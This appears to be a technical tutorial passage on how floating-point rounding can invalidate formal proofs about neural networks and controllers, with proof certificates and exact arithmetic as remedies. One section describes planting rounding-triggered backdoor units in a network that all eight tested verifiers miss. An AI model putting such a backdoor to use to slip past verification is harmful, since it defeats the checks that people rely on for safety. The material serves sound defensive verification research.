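Rounding can make a "no counterexample" result wrong in two ways. The solver may compute in floating point and return a wrong answer about the formula. Or the answer may be correct for the formula, but the formula describes a controller that calculates with real numbers, while the actual controller rounds.

The thermostat with a threshold of 20 shows the second problem. Suppose its controller stores the temperature as a 32-bit number. Near 20 degrees, these numbers are about 0.0000019 apart, so the controller stores a temperature of 20.0000009 as exactly 20. It leaves the heater on, and the next temperature is 22.0000008, which is outside the range. The proof was correct, but it covered a controller that doesn't round the temperature.

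The violation is tiny and matters only because the proof had no margin. This tree does no arithmetic, so the stored temperature is its only source of rounding. A neural network, by contrast, adds thousands of products and can round at each addition.

### Searching for a wrong proof

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed how to find such errors deliberately. They trained two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for colour photographs, and tested whether a verifier could be wrong about their robustness to small changes in the pixels. The verifier, MIPVerify, uses mixed-integer programming and is *complete*, meaning that it should either prove the property or find a counterexample.

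Their search has three steps:

1. Take an image for which MIPVerify has proved robustness, and dim it until the proof only just succeeds.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted change that brings the network closest to a wrong class.
3. Alter the pixels of the changed image at random by at most 0.0000002, run the real network, and keep any alteration that brings it closer to a mistake.

They tried this on 32 images from each dataset and with five ways of computing the network in the software library PyTorch, 320 cases in total. In 82 cases, they found an image that the network misclassified even though MIPVerify had ruled this out. Of these, 32 involved the Winograd algorithm, which is fast but produces larger rounding errors.

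The search steers each image to the edge of what MIPVerify can prove, so this is not the error rate of ordinary verification. The experiment also doesn't separate the two sources of error. MIPVerify's optimization program computes with 64-bit numbers and the networks with 32-bit numbers, and either could have caused a given error.

Jia and Rinard also tested CROWN, which uses linear bounds and sometimes fails to prove a true property. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits and for none of the dimmed ones, so its loose bounds prevented false proofs here. They then designed a network to make CROWN give a wrong answer. One unit in this network should always output 0, and the network compares that output with 0.0000001. CROWN declared the network robust, but rounding raised the unit's output above 0.0000001 in all five implementations.

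These failures involve dimmed or artificial inputs. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), an independent study, notes this limitation and reports violations for unaltered test images.

An obvious remedy is to prove robustness for changes of up to 0.1 and claim it only for 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this because nobody has proved that the numerical error is smaller than the difference. They discuss three alternatives:

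- An exact solver would remove the verifier's own errors, but its result would apply only to a network that also computes exactly.
- A solver that always rounds in the cautious direction could cover the network's rounding too, but only for a specific implementation.
- A network restricted to coarse multiples of fixed numbers could round away all numerical error, although researchers know less about training such networks.

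### Exact verification of an inexact network

Later work confirmed that a better verifier is not enough. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes networks with a hidden unit whose output depends on how the computer rounds. One such unit, for 32-bit floating-point numbers, adds 512 ones, then adds 16,777,216 and subtracts it. In that order the result is 512, which is also the exact answer. If the computer instead starts with 16,777,216 and adds the ones to it, each sum rounds back to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, which switches the network to wrong answers.

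All eight verifiers tested, including MIPVerify and a version of CROWN with branching, missed this backdoor and another that reacts to the number of bits. When the second backdoor was active, the network's accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11%. The backdoor with 512 ones never activated in the eight computing environments tested, although the order of addition that triggers it is legitimate.

An attacker has to plant such a unit, with weights in the millions. In a controller an engineer has trained, rounding probably shifts the outputs only slightly. If the engineer can prove that rounding shifts no score by more than E, the formula can include E as an error term. For a controller that picks the action with the lowest score, the formula should allow any action whose score is within 2E of the lowest.

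Finding E requires knowing how the deployed program does its arithmetic. According to Szász and colleagues, bound propagation is sound for the deployed network if both use the same fixed order of operations and rounding rules. They know of no verifier that is sound when the order can vary from run to run, as it often does on parallel hardware.

### What fractions cost

General-purpose SMT solvers avoid the first source of error by running simplex with fractions. In *Experiments on the feasibility of using a floating-point simplex* (2012), de Oliveira and Monniaux measured how much extra time this takes. They ran an exact and a floating-point simplex side by side inside the solver OpenSMT, on 634 standard problems that produced 38.6 million sets of inequalities.

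The exact version took 5 hours 27 minutes and the floating-point version 4 hours 45 minutes, only 13% less. Exact arithmetic added little time because the fractions stayed short. Of 15 billion numbers, only 0.007% were too long for the processor's ordinary integers.

The floating-point version gave 852 wrong answers, or about one in 45,000, spread over 11 of the 634 problems (1.7%). The share of problems affected matters more for safety than the share of wrong answers, because a single wrong "unsatisfiable" can discard the branch that contains the failure.

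Arithmetic with fractions becomes slow when the inequalities are *dense*, meaning that most variables appear in most of them, because each pivot then produces longer numerators and denominators. Neural networks tend to produce dense inequalities because each unit sums the outputs of a whole layer. Jia and Rinard report that the SMT-based tools for neural networks all used floating point, possibly for this reason. The proofs for the toy Pong tree came from Z3, which runs simplex in exact arithmetic.

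### Floating point searches, fractions decide

A solver can combine floating-point and exact arithmetic without risking a wrong answer. In *On using floating-point computations to help an exact linear arithmetic decision procedure*, Monniaux takes only the final arrangement from the floating-point simplex, meaning which variables are basic and which bound each nonbasic variable sits at. The exact simplex pivots straight to this arrangement and recomputes all values as fractions. It stops if they give a solution or show a contradiction, and otherwise continues pivoting.

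In the thermostat's "heater on, too hot" branch, the floating-point simplex drops the infinitesimal δ, so it treats x′ > 22 as x′ ≥ 22. It finds x = 20, s = 4 and x′ = 22, and wrongly reports a solution. The exact simplex starts from the same arrangement, with x basic. A bad starting arrangement can slow it down but cannot change its answer. It computes x = 20 + (10/9)δ, which exceeds the limit of 20. No other variable can change to lower x, so it reports the contradiction without another pivot.

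Monniaux found that the exact simplex needed no further pivots in 77% of 5,736 sets of inequalities from verification problems, and in 71% of 82 random dense ones. On the dense problems, the hybrid was faster than the then-current versions of the SMT solvers Yices and Z3. But when de Oliveira and Monniaux put a hybrid into OpenSMT, the solver took 13 hours 27 minutes on the 634 standard problems, compared with 11 hours 7 minutes using fractions alone. The hybrid could save little time because the average check took less than a millisecond.

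### A tree of refutations

Another approach lets the verifier round freely but requires it to write down a proof. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added this to Marabou, the solver used for the docking spacecraft. Their example is a network with two inputs and two ReLU units in a row:

z₁ = x₁ − x₂, z₂ = −2r₁, y = r₂,

where r₁ and r₂ are the outputs of the units. The query asks whether y can be between 0.25 and 0.5 when x₁ is between 2 and 3 and x₂ is between −1 and 1. The proof is a tree whose branches follow the solver's case splits:

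- First unit inactive: z₁ must be at most 0, but x₁ − x₂ is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
- First unit active, second inactive: r₂ must be 0, but y = r₂ is at least 0.25.
- Both units active: z₂ must be at least 0, but z₂ = −2x₁ + 2x₂ is at most −4 + 2 = −2.

Each of these cases is a *leaf* of the tree. When the contradiction comes from combining equations, Marabou stores the Farkas weights, like those in the thermostat's refutations. A checker confirms that the branches cover both cases of each unit, then computes the weighted sum at each leaf.

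Solvers also tighten bounds in ways that no weighted sum can express. For example, a ReLU unit's input never exceeds its output, so if the output is at most 5, the input is too. Marabou records such a step as a *lemma*, with the name of the rule and the weights that prove its premise. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

Isac and colleagues tested this on 180 queries about the ACAS Xu networks. Marabou found 113 unsatisfiable and produced proofs with more than 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per proof on average. Writing the proofs added an average of 5.7% to the running time. Checking them took 66.5% less time than solving the queries.

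The checker rejected 77 leaves from 16 of the 113 queries. Isac and colleagues passed each leaf to the SMT solver cvc5, which showed in under 20 seconds that the case was impossible. Marabou's answers were therefore correct, although some of its proofs contained errors.

In the thermostat example, a correct answer can come with a faulty proof. Suppose rounding changes the weight 0.9 to 0.9001. In the "heater on, too cold" branch, the sum is still a contradiction because the margin of 2.2 is larger than the error. In the "heater on, too hot" branch, the margin is 0. The sum becomes 0.0001x − 0.002 < 0, which is true for every x below 20, so these weights no longer prove that the branch is impossible, even though it still is.

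In these tests, Isac and colleagues turned off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs, so the 5.7% overhead is for a reduced version of the solver. Marabou also simplifies each query before the proof begins, and the proof does not cover this step. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) still lists proof production as compatible with only some of the solver's features.

Proof size is a more basic problem. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the proof tree can grow exponentially with the number of units. Isac and colleagues explain that a method that always gave short proofs would settle the major open problem of whether NP equals coNP, and such a method may not exist. Shorter proofs are still possible in particular cases, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) looks for them. *PICID* (2025) uses the proofs during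 the search, turning each refutation into a learned clause as an SMT solver does.

### Checking the checker

A proof checker can have its own bugs and rounding errors. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) addresses this with Imarabou, a checker for Marabou's proof trees. Its developers wrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and used the prover to certify the checks.

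Two preprints from December 2025 require the weights to be exact fractions. In *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025), the solver can be any untrusted program, because a small checker redoes the arithmetic exactly. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time to check one refutation grows in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions, though the number of leaves can still grow exponentially.

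The solver itself can also be verified. Spasić and Marić wrote the simplex method of Dutertre and de Moura in Isabelle/HOL, a *proof assistant*, or program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. In *Extending a Verified Simplex Algorithm* (2018), Thiemann added the features an SMT solver needs, such as reporting which inequalities conflict. The result is almost 10,000 lines long.

Thiemann compares using a verified checker with using a verified solver. A checker is much easier to verify, and the search can use any fast, unverified program. But the solver and checker must agree exactly on the format, including the order of the inequalities, and for one pair of tools this took several rounds of changes to both. A verified solver avoids this problem but is usually slower. The one available to Thiemann listed every branch of a formula separately and took more than a minute to check some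 proofs.

By 2026, these methods were reaching larger systems, but they still left some parts unchecked. *TorchLean* (2026) defines neural networks and checks certificates about them in the proof assistant Lean, but it does not verify the low-level code that runs the networks. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) combines solver results about a network with proofs about the system it controls. It leaves importing the solver's own proofs to future work, so users still have to trust the solver's answer.

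### What "δ-satisfiable" means

The SMT solver dReal accepts formulas with sines, cosines and products of variables, but it allows a small tolerance δ that the user chooses. If it returns "unsatisfiable", the original formula has no solution. If it returns "δ-satisfiable", this means only that a slightly weakened formula has a solution.

Suppose dReal checks the thermostat with δ = 0.001. The negated property requires x′ > 22, which the tolerance weakens to x′ > 21.999. A start at exactly 20 degrees meets the weakened condition, so dReal can return "δ-satisfiable" for the correct thermostat. It would return the same answer for the faulty thermostat with a threshold of 20.01, so the answer neither proves nor refutes the property. If the permitted maximum were 22.1, the correct thermostat would have enough margin for dReal to prove the property.

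*LLM2Cert* treats "δ-satisfiable" as unresolved. After a language model proposes a certificate, the program turns the certificate's requirements into separate conditions and sends most of them to SMT solvers, including dReal, with a limit of 30 seconds each. Conditions that the solvers cannot settle go to Lean, where a language model writes a proof and revises it using Lean's error messages. Lean accepts only a complete proof of the original condition, so a mistake by the language model cannot get a false condition accepted.

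The program verified certificates for 81 of 105 test problems. Its developers then checked these 81 certificates again with each method alone.

| Method | Polynomial systems verified, of 41 | Mean time | Other systems verified, of 40 | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solvers only | 41 | 1.65 seconds | 18 | 8.3 seconds |
| Lean only | 30 | 512 seconds | 34 | 638 seconds |
| SMT solvers, then Lean | 41 | 2.49 seconds | 40 | 239 seconds |

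The times are averages over the systems each method verified. The bottom row is complete by design because the 81 certificates are the ones the combined method had already verified. The other two rows show that Lean is most useful for systems with functions such as cosines, while the solvers are hundreds of times faster on polynomials.

The 81 certificates have 296 conditions in total, of which Lean checked 43. The other 253 rest on an SMT solver's answer of "unsatisfiable", which *LLM2Cert* accepts without a proof.

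Lean's proofs are also about real numbers, so they do not cover a controller that rounds. A margin in the proof can account for the rounding error. In one example, the safe region is a disc of radius 1, and the certificate is 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is 0 on the edge. Lean proved that the certificate rises at a rate of at least 0.3 there, so the system moves back inside. The controller's two outputs add directly to the rates of change of x₁ and x₂, so an error of size e in the outputs lowers this rate by at most 2e. The safety result therefore still holds for any error below 0.15, and the error from 32-bit rounding in a formula as short as this controller's is about a million times smaller.
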